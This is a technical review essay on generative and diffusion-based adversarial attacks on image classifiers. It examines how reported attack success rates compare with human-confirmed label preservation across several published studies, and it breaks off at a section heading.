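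Software can do better if it also has the original image. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, trained a program on 13 measures, most of which compare an altered image directly with its original. For one of their two collections, made up of CIFAR-10 photographs, they counted an alteration as valid only if people gave both versions the same label, "car" or "not car", so they were testing label preservation. Over both collections, the program was on average 15 percentage points more accurate than a threshold on VAE reconstruction error alone. Accuracy rose to 97% when people labeled the images on which the program had low confidence, but they had to label between a quarter and three-quarters of each collection.

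This approach needs an original to compare against, and a generator that makes images from a random latent vector has no human-labelled original. A label check for these images has to take the intended class as an input and decide whether the image shows it. A program that does this is another image classifier, and it is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier under test.

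## Maryam and others, 2024: VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

The tools in the 2022 study differed in both their generators and their searches, so when an image from one of them no longer matched its label, either could have been the cause. In 2024 Maryam, Riccio and two colleagues changed only the generator, running the same genetic search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. They tested five tasks with two step sizes, and 364 people judged the images. With the larger step size, the search changed the classifier's output for 1,104 of 1,108 starting points, or 99.6%. People confirmed 363 of those 1,104 images, about a third.

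### The genetic search

The five tasks were MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and two ImageNet classes, "teddy bear" and "pizza". The group made 100 seeds for each task and generator. The VAE's seeds came from real test images, while the GAN and the diffusion model started from random vectors.

Maryam and others dropped every seed whose image the target classifier already mislabelled. At least 69 of 100 seeds remained for the GANs and the diffusion models. The VAEs reproduced large photographs so badly that only 14 teddy bear seeds and 25 pizza seeds remained.

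From each remaining seed, the search goes through these steps:

1. Make 25 variants of the seed by adding random noise to it. The noise for each entry is a draw from a standard normal distribution multiplied by the step size δ.
2. Generate an image from each variant and score it with the classifier.
3. If the lowest score is negative, return that image and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the 10 variants with the lowest scores. If the best score has not improved since the last round, double δ. If it has, put δ back to its starting value.
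5. Make 15 new variants. For each one, cut two of the survivors at the same random point, join the first part of one to the second part of the other, and add noise. Clip any entry that has left the generator's normal range, then return to step 2.

The search gives up after 250 rounds. It needs only the classifier's confidence scores, so it also works on a classifier whose inner workings the tester can't see. The score, which testers call a fitness function, is the same quantity as the untargeted loss in the attack by Dunn's group. For an image x with intended label y, it is

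fitness(x) = σ_y(x) − max σ_i(x), taken over all classes i other than y,

where σ_i(x) is the classifier's confidence in class i. If the classifier gives a digit 70% for the intended 5 and 20% for a 6, the fitness is 0.5. At 45% for the 5 and 46% for the 6 it is −0.01, and the search is over.

The group set the starting value of δ by measuring the range of latent values over 1,000 seeds and dividing it by 10,000 for small steps or 1,000 for large ones. For a standard normal latent vector, that is roughly a thousandth or a hundredth of a standard deviation per entry. But δ can grow quickly, since ten rounds in a row without improvement multiply it by 1,024. Only the clipping limits how far the search can move from its seed, whereas Song and colleagues penalised movement beyond a tenth of a standard deviation.

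### From 100% to about 4%

Two Mechanical Turk workers judged each image, much as in the 2022 study. The table shows what happened to the diffusion model's images, from the search to the workers' judgments.

| Task | Steps | Seeds | Misclassified | Agreed valid | Kept the label | Confirmed, of misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Large | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | Small | 95 | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23% |
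| SVHN | Large | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| "Teddy bear" | Large | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| "Pizza" | Large | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

In all five runs with large steps, the reported success rate is 100%. The human-confirmed rate is 4 out of 95 for house numbers and 63 out of 73 for pizzas. From the reported rates alone, a reader would think the two classifiers were equally easy to fool.

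The 4% is a lower bound because it counts only the 22 images that both workers called valid. The other 73 include images that both called invalid and images they disagreed on, and the paper doesn't separate the two. Maryam and colleagues say they excluded the disagreements, but their validity rate of 23.16% is 22 divided by all 95 images, which includes the disagreements.

In the 2022 study, assessors disagreed about validity on 24% to 32% of the SVHN images, depending on the tool. If disagreement was as common here, it affected at most about 30 of the 95 images. Even if all of those were real errors, the confirmed rate would be 36%, still far below 100%. Sampling error matters less, because with 4 successes in 95, the true rate is probably between 1% and 10%.

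Two workers can also agree that an image shows a digit but name different digits. The paper doesn't explain how these images were scored. If both workers had to choose the intended label, the count of 4 excludes them. If one vote was enough, the count may include some of them, and the confirmed rate could be even lower.

On SVHN, 100 starting seeds produced at most 15 misclassified images that were valid and kept their label. That best result was 15 of 66 misclassifications, or 23%. In conference slides from 2025, Maryam and colleagues put the share of misclassifications that met both conditions at 15% or less, but that figure is the share of starting seeds.

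The search is now a public tool with a web interface. *GIFTbench* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) warns users that misclassified images may be invalid or may have lost their class, and that only validated ones are reliable evidence about robustness. The interface, however, reports the percentage of seeds that led to a misclassification and the average number of rounds. Someone who repeated the SVHN experiment would see the 100% on the screen but would need a human study to find the 4%.

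### Generator, subject and class

The next table gives the confirmed share of misclassified images for all three generators, with large steps.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36% (36 of 99) | 44% (42 of 96) | 14% (12 of 87) |
| SVHN | 12% (8 of 66) | 18% (15 of 83) | 4% (4 of 95) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% (4 of 39) | 7% (5 of 69) | 43% (37 of 87) |
| "Teddy bear" | 64% (9 of 14) | 27% (23 of 85) | 53% (46 of 87) |
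| "Pizza" | 60% (15 of 25) | 44% (44 of 99) | 86% (63 of 73) |

No generator was best on every dataset. The diffusion model did worst on both kinds of digit and far better than the others on CIFAR-10. The paper's claim that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10 is wrong, because 32 is the difference between 37 and 5, and the ratio is about seven. On ImageNet, the VAE's percentages look competitive, but they are based on the few seeds that survived. Out of 100 starting seeds, the VAE produced 9 confirmed teddy bears and the diffusion model produced 46.

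Maryam and colleagues conclude that simple generators suffice for simple images and that diffusion models are worth the extra computation for complex ones. They suggest that low-resolution images with little variety contain too little information for the diffusion process to work well. But resolution can't be the whole explanation. The diffusion model's confirmed rate was 4% on SVHN and 43% on CIFAR-10, although both datasets contain 32 by 32 pixel colour images and the group used the same classifier design for both.

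The subject probably matters more. A small change to one stroke can turn a house number into a different one, whereas turning a horse into a truck means redrawing the picture. The diffusion model was also a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on a huge and varied set of images, and Maryam and colleagues only fine-tuned it for each task. It could presumably generate animals and vehicles well even before fine-tuning. The VAEs and GANs had no such pretraining, so the comparison doesn't reflect generator type alone.

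Nobody showed the seeds to people before the search, but the classifier's labels give some indication of whether the generator drew a bad image or the search damaged it. The MNIST classifier, with a listed accuracy of 99.5%, gave the intended label to only 87 of the diffusion model's 100 seeds, compared with 99 of the GAN's. The diffusion model was therefore probably drawing poor digits from the start, which the group attributes to its having learned from colour images and having to adapt to greyscale. On SVHN, 95 of its 100 seeds got the intended label, in line with that classifier's 95.2% accuracy, so those images seem to have been fine until the search changed them.

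Some images may have changed class partly because of the diffusion model's guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows the prompt. The group used 3.5 for the seeds and 1.4 during the search, and wrote that this helps images keep their label while the search alters them. But by the paper's own description, a lower value loosens the connection to the prompt, which makes the label easier to lose. The group used the same settings for all five tasks, so they can't explain why pizza images kept their class and house numbers didn't.

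Even within ImageNet, the share of valid images that kept their label differed greatly between classes. The teddy bear and pizza tests used the same search, the same classifier and separately fine-tuned copies of the same diffusion model. People judged almost all the images in both sets valid, but any recognisable object counted as valid. Only 56% of the valid teddy bears kept their label (49% with small steps), compared with 86% of the valid pizzas. The GAN's teddy bears also kept their label less often than its pizzas.

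The paper doesn't report what people saw in place of the teddy bears. For pizza, *GIFTbench* shows four images that the classifier called "trifle". Seen from above, the toppings look like cream and red berries. If people still see a pizza, such an image exposes the sort of weakness a tester hopes to find, and most of the pizza images seem to have done so.

### Why the search ends among ambiguous images

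As an image moves through latent space from a clear 5 to a clear 6, at some point people stop seeing a 5, and at some point the classifier's answer changes. If the classifier's answer changes first, every image between the two points is a real error, and the search will return one of them. If people stop seeing a 5 first, the search returns an image that is no longer a 5, and the classifier's answer has only changed late. With a good classifier, the two points nearly coincide, so the search stops at an image that people are unsure about.

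The fitness function favours ambiguous digits from the first round, because a 5 with a trace of a 6 is more likely to be among the 10 survivors. The search can reach such digits whenever the generator can blend one class into another, even if the classifier has no weakness that would make it confuse an odd but unmistakable 5 with another digit.

The reported success rate could therefore be 100% even against a perfect classifier. The search would continue until the image showed another class, which the classifier would correctly name. Only the generator's class input and the clipping can prevent this, and the recount shows how often they fail. The doubling rule makes this worse for good classifiers. When a classifier keeps giving the right answer, the score stops improving and the steps grow, so the images become more and more distorted.

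Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, tested this link between confused classifiers and confused people. They used their VAE search to make images that would confuse a classifier, then asked people whether each image looked like either of two classes. More than 500 people gave about 18,000 answers on 800 images. Participants found the searched images more confusing than those from other generation methods, often recognised both classes in them, and took longer to answer. Kang and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that their VAE has learned what real images look like, but images without an agreed label are a problem for measuring robustness.

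They also argue that a generator with a class input would have trouble making such confusing images. The comparison by Maryam and colleagues only partly supports this. Their GANs had a class input and their VAEs did not. With large steps, 63% of the GANs' valid digits kept their labels on MNIST, compared with 49% of the VAEs'. On SVHN, the figures were 50% and 31%. On the three photographic tasks, the VAEs kept a larger share, though on at most 20 valid images each.

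A small final step in the search barely crosses the classifier's boundary, while a large one can end well inside another class, where people see that class too. This may have happened with the diffusion model's images of house numbers. Starting from the same 95 seeds, the large steps produced 29 more misclassified images than the small ones, but 11 fewer confirmed errors. The share of misclassified images confirmed as errors fell from 23% to 4%, a drop too large to put down to chance (p < 0.001).

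Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation, which is fair as a statement about the average. With larger steps, the confirmed share fell in eight of the fifteen pairings of task and generator, rose in five and stayed level in two. Overall, it fell from 38% to 33%. The number of confirmed errors rose from 271 to 363, because small steps often failed to change the classifier's output. With the VAE on MNIST, they changed it for only 4 of 99 seeds. A tester who can have every image checked may well prefer large steps, but they make the measurement slightly worse for one who relies on the reported rate.

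Maryam and colleagues call for tighter limits on latent vectors, and later methods restrict the search, for example through the truncation that Merabishvili and colleagues tested. Filtering the images afterwards is another option. In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a validator on human judgements, and its results matched people's judgements more often than those of older validators did. But the training judgements were only about validity, so this validator can't be expected to catch a changed label either.

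### Ordinary classifiers and two ImageNet classes

The study used one classifier per dataset, none of them trained to resist attacks, so its results compare generators and can't be used to rank classifiers. The listed accuracies were 99.5% on MNIST, 95.2% on SVHN, 86.4% on CIFAR-10 and 75.0% on ImageNet. Because of the selection effect, the 86% for pizza might also have been lower with a better classifier.

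Weissl and colleagues later ran the diffusion version of the search against three other ImageNet classifiers, including a large vision transformer. The search again changed the classifier's output every time. People saw the intended class in 46% of their judgements, lower than either ImageNet figure in the original study. The selection effect predicts this, but the result is very weak support because the human survey included only four of these images, two pizzas and two teddy bears.

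In the same experiment, the classifier's new predicted class was not among its original top two for 75% to 84% of the images. This complicates the idea that an attack moves an image from one class to the next. With a thousand classes, an untargeted search apparently crosses whichever class boundary it happens to reach, and the resulting image may not resemble anything in particular.

The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Weissl and colleagues built their own method on a more recent model, and the images it generated kept their label far more often. They also replaced the genetic search with one that follows gradients and penalises changes to the image, so the improvement can't be attributed to the newer model alone.

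The ImageNet results cover 2 of the 1,000 classes, and both are easy for people to name. Many of the other classes are dog breeds, and a worker who can't tell two terriers apart in ordinary photographs can't confirm the label of a generated image.

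## Diffusion attacks on ImageNet classifiers, 2023 to 2026, and the checks their authors ran

Maryam and colleagues searched a diffusion model's latent vectors much as earlier attacks had searched a GAN's, an approach other researchers had already abandoned. In 2023 Chen, Gao and colleagues objected in *AdvDiffuser* that changing a GAN's latent vector alters what the picture shows, so the resulting images are "often semantically vague and of poor quality". They and several later groups instead used the target classifier to guide a diffusion model as it generated each image. These groups report success rates close to 100%, in some cases even against classifiers trained to resist noise. Two of the groups also asked people what the images showed.

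### How a classifier steers the drawing

Call the half-finished image at step t of a diffusion model's denoising x_t. At each step, a network estimates the direction in which x_t would become more like a real image of the requested class y. This direction is the gradient ∇ log p(x_t | y), also called the score. The attack adds a second gradient, which points towards higher confidence in a wrong class ỹ. The step then follows

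∇ log p(x_t | y) + s · ∇ log f(ỹ | x_t),

where f(ỹ | x_t) is the target classifier's confidence in ỹ and s is a weight chosen by the attacker. With s = 0, the model draws an ordinary picture of class y. The technique, called classifier guidance, began as a way to make a diffusion model draw a chosen class, with a classifier pulling towards that class. The attack has the classifier pull towards a class that the picture should not show.

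An ordinary classifier is not trained on half-finished images and classifies them poorly. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, pass these images directly to the classifier and find that its guidance has little effect in the early steps. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024) introduce an attack called ScoreAG in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*. It first uses the diffusion network to predict the finished image from the half-finished one, x_t, and then passes the prediction to the classifier.

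Kollovieh and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' theorem. If s is 1 and both gradients are exact, the final images are a fair sample of those the generator would produce for class y and the classifier would label ỹ. This is the sample a tester wants, provided every image generated for class y really shows class y. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a thousand images generated for the class "tiger" shows a tiger cat, and that the classifier labels one in a thousand tigers as a tiger cat. Exact guidance would then produce about as many real tiger cats as misclassified tigers.

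In theory, raising the weight s favours real tiger cats over misread tigers. The weight acts as an exponent on the classifier's confidence, so images with the highest confidence gain most. If the classifier's confidence is 95% for real tiger cats and 50% for misread tigers, raising s from 1 to 10 multiplies the odds in favour of real tiger cats by (0.95/0.5)⁹, or about 320.

Collins, French and colleagues (2025) suggest in *NatADiff* that an ordinary classifier's gradient leads the attack to the nearest misclassified point, which usually lies very close to a natural image. The result is nearly the picture that the diffusion model would have generated without the attack, plus faint noise, so its label is about as reliable as that of an unattacked image. A robust classifier has fewer such points close by, so the guidance may have to change what the picture shows.

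Kollovieh and colleagues measured the effect of the weight, s, on CIFAR-10. At s = 0, the classifier did about as well as on real photographs. Its accuracy had fallen substantially by s = 0.125, and the images stayed coherent up to 0.5. At 1.0, the classifier agreed with the intended label less often than random guessing would, and the images had visibly deteriorated. Collins and colleagues, who scale the gradient differently, raised their weight from 20 to 200, and the attack's success rate on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, rose from 38% to 96%. The images also moved further from real photographs on an automatic measure, though each setting had only 50 images.

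### What ties each image to its class

When AdvDiffuser starts from a photograph, it protects the main object with a mask. A method called Grad-CAM marks the regions that a classifier relies on to recognise a class, giving each pixel a value m between 0 and 1. After each denoising step, the program runs a small norm-bounded attack on the half-finished image and then blends in the original:

x_{t−1} = m · (original, with matching noise) + (1 − m) · (attacked image).

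The mask is meant to keep the object close to the photograph while letting the background change. However, the mask comes from the classifier under attack. If that classifier recognises sharks by the water around them, the mask preserves the water and lets the attack change the shark.

AdvDiffuser can also generate images from scratch. It then has no photograph to blend in, so only the class given to the diffusion model keeps the image consistent with its label. Chen and colleagues tested this on the face classifier that Song's group had attacked in 2018, and report 99.1% success compared with 91.1% for the GAN search. But 91.1% matches the share of images that people confirmed in the 2018 study, so the comparison seems to be between a reported success rate and a human-confirmed one.

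Another of their experiments may hint at wrong labels. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on AdvDiffuser's output. The one trained on altered photographs scored 81.8% on clean test images, and the one trained on new images scored only 61.2%. Wrong labels in the training data would have this effect, but so would images that are harder to learn from, and the second classifier did resist small pixel changes better than the first.

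AdvDiff makes only new images. It uses classifier-free guidance to generate an image of a given class. The network predicts the noise with and without the class, and exaggerates the difference. After each finished image, the program also uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the starting noise and draws again, up to five times on ImageNet. Dai and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as an image generated for class y that the classifier does not label y. Their formula omits the human label o(x) from the definition by Song's group, although they still require in the text that people see class y.

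ScoreAG can generate new images or alter existing photographs. For new images, it relies on the class input alone. For altered photographs, it adds a third gradient, with its own weight, that penalises the squared difference between the original and the predicted finished image.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, tie the image to a "concept", such as one particular corgi. They fine-tune a diffusion model on a few photographs of the dog, use it to make many more in new poses and places, and treat the enlarged set as a sample of everything that still counts as this dog. The attack then draws images with probability

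p(x) ∝ p_victim(x | ỹ) · p_concept(x),

where the first factor is high when the classifier sees the wrong class and the second when the image resembles the dog. Zhang and colleagues report higher targeted success rates than an attack that starts from a single photograph.

They also prove that, under their assumptions, spreading out p_concept brings it closer to p_victim, which should make a concept easier to attack. This holds up to the point where a typical image of the concept is as far from the concept's centre as a typical image from p_victim. But the theorem does not take labels into account, and a concept loose enough to include other animals would be easier still to attack. The risk that an image's true label changes is greatest with robust classifiers because, as Zhang and colleagues note, images that these classifiers score highly for the target class tend to look like that class.

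The researchers keep the best sample from each batch. In small batches, a person can pick out the images that still show the concept. In large ones, they sort the samples by how highly the classifier ranks the target class. One way to break ties is to take the sample with the lowest classifier confidence, on the grounds that samples with very high confidence have drifted from the concept. This filter is sensible, but it relies on the confidence of a classifier that the attack is built to mislead.

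The other four attacks report these figures on ImageNet classifiers.

| Attack | Images | Target classifier | Reported result | Evidence about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | Altered photographs | WideResNet-50-2, adversarially trained | 0.5% accuracy left | Similarity scores, sample pictures |
| AdvDiff | New | ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.8% success | Quality scores, sample pictures |
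| AdvDiff | New | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 99.3% success | Quality scores, sample pictures |
| ScoreAG | Altered photographs | WideResNet-50-2, adversarially trained | 2.5% accuracy left | Human labels, but on CIFAR-10 |
| NatADiff | New | ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.9% to 99.3% success | Human labels on 60 images |

### What the automatic scores measure

Dai and colleagues recognise that a high success rate can hide bad images. They write that some of the GAN attack's successes should count as failures, either because the image is distorted or because it shows the target class (a "flipped-label" image). To find the "true" success rate, they turn to image-quality scores, above all the Inception Score:

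IS = exp( average over images of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ).

Here p(y | x) is the list of confidences that a separate classifier gives for image x, p(y) is the average of those lists over all the images, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is higher when each image has a clear label and the labels vary across images. Under attack, a BigGAN generator's score fell from 250 to 129, while the score of AdvDiff's diffusion model fell from 386 to 344. Dai and colleagues conclude that the GAN often produced flipped or low-quality images.

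The score can't show whether they are right about the GAN, because its formula doesn't include the intended label. Suppose a generator draws perfect digits that are always one too high, so that it draws a 4 when asked for a 3 and a 0 when asked for a 9. It gets the maximum score of 10, because the separate classifier labels every image with full confidence and the ten digits appear equally often. A generator that drew the right digits would get the same score. A fall in the score isn't specific evidence of flipped labels either, since blurred images also lower it.

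Fréchet inception distance (FID), which the 2021 contest also used, has the same gap. A network turns every image into a list of features. If m and C are the mean and covariance of those lists for the attack images, and m_w and C_w are the same for real images, then

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^{1/2} ),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A low value means that the two collections look alike overall. The off-by-one generator produces the same collection of digits as a correct one, so its FID is the same too. Kollovieh and colleagues point out that FID describes whole distributions and doesn't suit single images, whereas a tester needs a label for each image.

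CLIP looks more promising because it can take the intended class as an input. It is a pair of networks that map images and text to vectors in one shared space, so a tester can measure how well an image fits the word "tiger" by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. But an image of a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper can fit both names well, and no particular cosine value separates a tiger from something that partly resembles one. The tester could compare the image with every class name and take the best match, but CLIP would then be another image classifier that makes its own mistakes.

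### ScoreAG's human study

Kollovieh and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for their study. They explain that larger datasets contain many classes that only experts can tell apart, and that choosing a few easy ones would have biased the result. They hired 60 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to label 200 images. Half the images came from attacks, and participants saw those first so that they couldn't learn the answers from the clean versions. Participants could choose one of the ten classes or "Other / I don't know". The majority answer counted as the human label.

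| 50 images of each kind | Classifier gives the intended label | Most people give the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| New images, no guidance | 94% | 94% |
| Altered photographs | 2% | 94% |
| New images, guided and misclassified | 0% | 70% |

The second row shows the control that the 2018 GAN study lacked. People recognised 47 of 50 images generated without the attack and 35 of 50 generated with it (p < 0.01). The guidance caused some of that drop by damaging the images. The rest may be due to selection, because the group kept only misclassified images.

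For new images, the guidance weight was 0.125, the lowest nonzero value that Kollovieh and colleagues tested. FID was still low at that setting and the pictures still looked coherent, but in about three of every ten supposed successes, most people did not see the intended class. This estimate comes from 50 images, so the true share could be from roughly a fifth to a little under a half.

The altered photographs did much better, although the attack had changed them by an average L2 distance of 0.68, 36% more than the usual budget on CIFAR-10. At least 46 of the 50 must have fooled the classifier while people still recognised them correctly, so the human-confirmed success rate was at least 92%. Starting from an original photograph seems to preserve the label far better than starting from a class input.

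People in the study apparently saw only images aimed at an ordinary network, so the study doesn't cover the attack's most striking results, which were on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. ScoreAG left those classifiers with 38% to 48% accuracy, while the best norm-bounded attack left 68% to 85%. Following a robust network's gradients tends to make an image look like the target class, so the 94% may not carry over to images aimed at these classifiers. The study also provides little evidence about ImageNet. Kollovieh and colleagues print a selection of new ImageNet images meant to show an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, and claim only that "most of them" have the right content.

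They call human studies critical for unrestricted attacks and note that none of the unrestricted attacks they used as baselines had one.

### NatADiff steers towards the boundary on purpose

Most attacks produce images near the boundary between two classes because their search stops there, but NatADiff targets the boundary deliberately. Collins and colleagues note that real photographs that fool classifiers often contain something typical of the wrong class, and they want to generate images that cause the same kind of error. In one of their examples, a classifier mistakes a school bus beside a snowbank for a snowplough, apparently because it has learned to associate snowploughs with snow.

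To do so, they give the diffusion model two prompts. For a tiger that the classifier should call toilet paper, one prompt is "tiger" and the other "toilet paper and tiger". Write v_y for the change that the first prompt makes to the network's noise estimate, and v_both for the change that the second makes. The class part of each step is then

ε(x_t) + ω(1 − μ) · v_y + ρμ · v_both,

where ε(x_t) is the estimate without any prompt. Both ω and ρ are 7.5, and μ sets how much the second prompt counts. At μ = 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, "tiger" has a weight of 6 and the double prompt 1.5.

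Collins and colleagues also add the classifier's gradient, averaged over several transformed copies of the predicted image. Cropping or rotation usually stops faint adversarial noise from working, so the averaged gradient favours changes that people can see. If the finished image doesn't fool the classifier, the program raises the guidance weight and tries again, up to five times. The reported success rates therefore allow several attempts per image.

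The group varied μ in runs that used ResNet-50 as the guiding classifier and randomly chosen target classes. The average in the table covers nine classifiers, including ResNet-50.

| μ | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID to ordinary ImageNet photographs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 95.2% | 52.1% | 26.1 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 95.4% | 53.4% | 26.6 | 63.6 |
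| 0.2 | 96.9% | 56.8% | 26.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.3 | 97.4% | 60.1% | 27.6 | 63.8 |
| 0.4 | 98.5% | 65.1% | 28.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 69.5% | 32.0 | 61.7 |

μ = 0.5 scores best in every column, but Collins and colleagues found that large values of μ put both objects in the picture or replaced the intended object with the target. The pictures became cleaner as they stopped matching their labels, and both scores improved. A group that tuned its attack on these scores alone would have chosen μ = 0.5, where some of the classifier's counted errors correctly name an object in the picture.

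Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 by looking at the pictures. The right value seemed to differ between pairs of classes, so a single setting is a compromise. They also plotted the attack images for 12 pairs of classes, using ResNet-50's internal features, and found that the images form clusters between the true class and the target. They take this as a sign that the method works as intended. But ResNet-50 is the classifier under attack, so the plot can't show which side of the boundary a person would put the images on.

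### Twenty-two people and sixty images

To check that μ = 0.2 keeps the label, Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 random NatADiff images made with ResNet-50. They asked whether each image contained the true class, the adversarial class or neither. The answers were 91% true class, 7% adversarial class and 2% neither.

ResNet-50 misclassified about 98% of such images, so if the 60 images are typical, between 89% and 91% were both misclassified and recognized by people as the intended class. That is much better than the 46% that people confirmed when Weissl's group ran the genetic diffusion search on ImageNet, though the two studies used different classes and questions.

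But the question had no option for "both", and an attack that prompts for "toilet paper and tiger" is especially likely to produce both. Someone who sees a tiger lying among toilet rolls will presumably answer "tiger", and the image then counts as a confirmed error even though the classifier named something in the picture. The 91% shows that the true class was usually present, but the adversarial class may have been present too.

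The group limited the study to 148 ImageNet classes that it considered easy to recognise, because untrained people do badly on categories such as dog breeds. By ImageNet's standard numbering, the list still includes about fifteen dog breeds. The main experiments draw on a thousand classes, and the untargeted version makes judging harder because it targets the class whose name CLIP places closest to the true one. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to confusions between similar breeds, which most people couldn't judge.

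The small number of images may also make the result less precise. Twenty-two people each judged 60 images, giving 1,320 answers, but if they mostly agreed on each image, the result is only about as precise as 60 answers would be, and the true share could be between about 80% and 96%. The paper doesn't report how much they agreed.

Collins and colleagues compare their 9% of unconfirmed answers with a 10% flip rate on MNIST, which they attribute to the 2024 version of the AdvDiff paper. They add that an attacker could look through the images and discard the bad ones. This makes the problem minor for a real attacker, but a table of success rates still includes the bad images.

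### Transfer to other classifiers

NatADiff's main claimed advantage is that its images also fool classifiers that weren't used to make them. Images that its untargeted version made using ResNet-50 fooled eight other networks 64% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the group's own version of AdvDiff's guidance. The same eight networks misclassified only 7% of images with PGD noise, compared with 6% of unaltered photographs.

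The human study covers only 60 images and one guiding classifier. Because of the selection effect, its unconfirmed 9% makes up a larger share of other classifiers' apparent failures, since any good classifier should assign the target class to a picture that really shows it. With random targets, ViT-H, the largest network in the test, misclassified 36.8% of the images made with ResNet-50. If the unconfirmed 9% all counted as errors there, they would make up a quarter of ViT-H's apparent failures, compared with about a tenth of ResNet-50's.

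The comparison with unaltered photographs is also uneven. The networks classify nearly all of the photographs correctly, but NatADiff generates new images, and the results table has no row for images generated without an attack. The weakest guidance setting gives a rough estimate of that missing baseline. When ViT-H guided the generation at a weight of 20, it misclassified 30% of the images, and the other eight networks, which the attack did not target, misclassified 24% to 34%. So perhaps a quarter of the images would be classified differently from their intended label with hardly any attack. The attack itself may therefore account for 35 to 40 percentage points of the 64% transfer rate, rather than the nearly 60 suggested by the comparison with photographs.

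Collins and colleagues discount the highest average success rate in their main comparison of attacks, the 73% reached when ViT-H guided image generation towards random targets. They found that the diffusion model had difficulty following the guidance of such a strong classifier and filled the images with artefacts, which "artificially inflate" the rate. The Inception Score did reflect this problem, dropping to 15.3 because the images were unclear, although it had risen when images were clear but showed the wrong thing.

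### The case for these attacks

Even with these adjustments, guided diffusion finds errors that added noise does not. In one ScoreAG example, the attack removes a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier then labels the shark a "hammerhead". The change is far outside any standard norm ball, but people still see the same shark. It shows a tester that the classifier had been relying on the fish, which noise that produces the same wrong answer would not reveal.

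The attacks can also produce as many different images as a tester wants, without needing a labelled photograph for each. Chen et al. and Kollovieh et al. both argue that this allows a broader test than making small changes to a fixed set of photographs.

Collins and colleagues tested whether their NatADiff images rely on fragile noise to fool classifiers. They used DiffPure, a defence that adds some noise to an image and then has a diffusion model clean it, which removes most small perturbations. PGD's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 99.4% to 21.9%, while untargeted NatADiff's fell from 99.3% to 71.3%. Averaging the classifier's predictions over cropped, rotated and grey copies of the image stopped most PGD attacks but hardly affected NatADiff, which still succeeded 96.6% of the time. The errors must therefore come largely from what the pictures show. A clear picture of the target class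 would also pass both tests, so the results are convincing only because most people in the user study still saw the true class.

The claim that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors has weaker support. Collins and colleagues measured the images' FID to ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. For ResNet-50 with random targets, NatADiff's images were closer to ImageNet-A than those from plain classifier guidance, with an FID of 77.3 compared with 92.4. With similar classes as targets, NatADiff's images were farther away, at 95.9 compared with 92.7. This second version had the 64% transfer rate, so the images that fooled the most classifiers were not the closest to natural errors by this measure.

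## The SCOOTER study, 2025: whether people notice that an image was altered

Many attacks alter a photograph instead of generating a new image, and their designers often say that people won't notice the change. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues tested six published attacks and found that people noticed the changes from all six. The researchers did not ask participants what the images showed, so their results don't measure how many of the classifier's apparent errors were real.

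### What the definition requires and what people judged

The definition by Fazlija and colleagues requires that people give the altered image the same label as the original, that the classifier give it a different one, and that people not notice the alteration.

Participants judged only whether the images looked modified. Software determined whether an attack had succeeded by comparing the classifier's output with the original photograph's label. This assumes that the altered image still shows the same thing, which nobody checked.

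The third condition sets a tolerance for average ratings, so it applies to an attack's images as a group. An attack could pass even if half its images looked slightly more real than ordinary photographs and the other half slightly less. The altered images are also compared with photographs from ImageNet, which contains many grainy, badly lit snapshots, so an altered image can be just as grainy without failing the test.

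The study leaves out attacks that generate images from scratch, such as the GAN search by Song and colleagues, AdvDiff and NatADiff.

### Participants, photographs and classifier

The team ran a separate experiment for each attack, with 50 to 74 participants in each and 346 in all. They invited 599 people through Prolific and kept those who passed every check. The first check used five colour-vision images, since many attacks change colours. Participants then saw six pairs of images and had to pick the edited one in at least five. The team had edited these images by hand with an online photo editor, so that participants wouldn't learn to recognise a particular attack.

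Each participant rated 106 images, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were unaltered photographs and fifty came from the attack. The other six were attention checks. Three of these were badly corrupted, and three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. The team excluded anyone who failed two checks.

The study used 2,966 photographs from ImageNet. The team used a revised set of labels to keep only photographs that show exactly one ImageNet object, so they rejected one that shows both a teddy bear and a cradle. They also removed photographs with watermarks, coloured borders or visible filters, which people might have taken for signs of an attack.

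The target classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust ResNet-50 on the RobustBench leaderboard for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The team also picked photographs that this network classified correctly with high confidence. Both choices make the classifier harder to fool, so the attacks probably had to make larger and more visible changes than against an ordinary network.

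### Three attacks on colour and three with diffusion models

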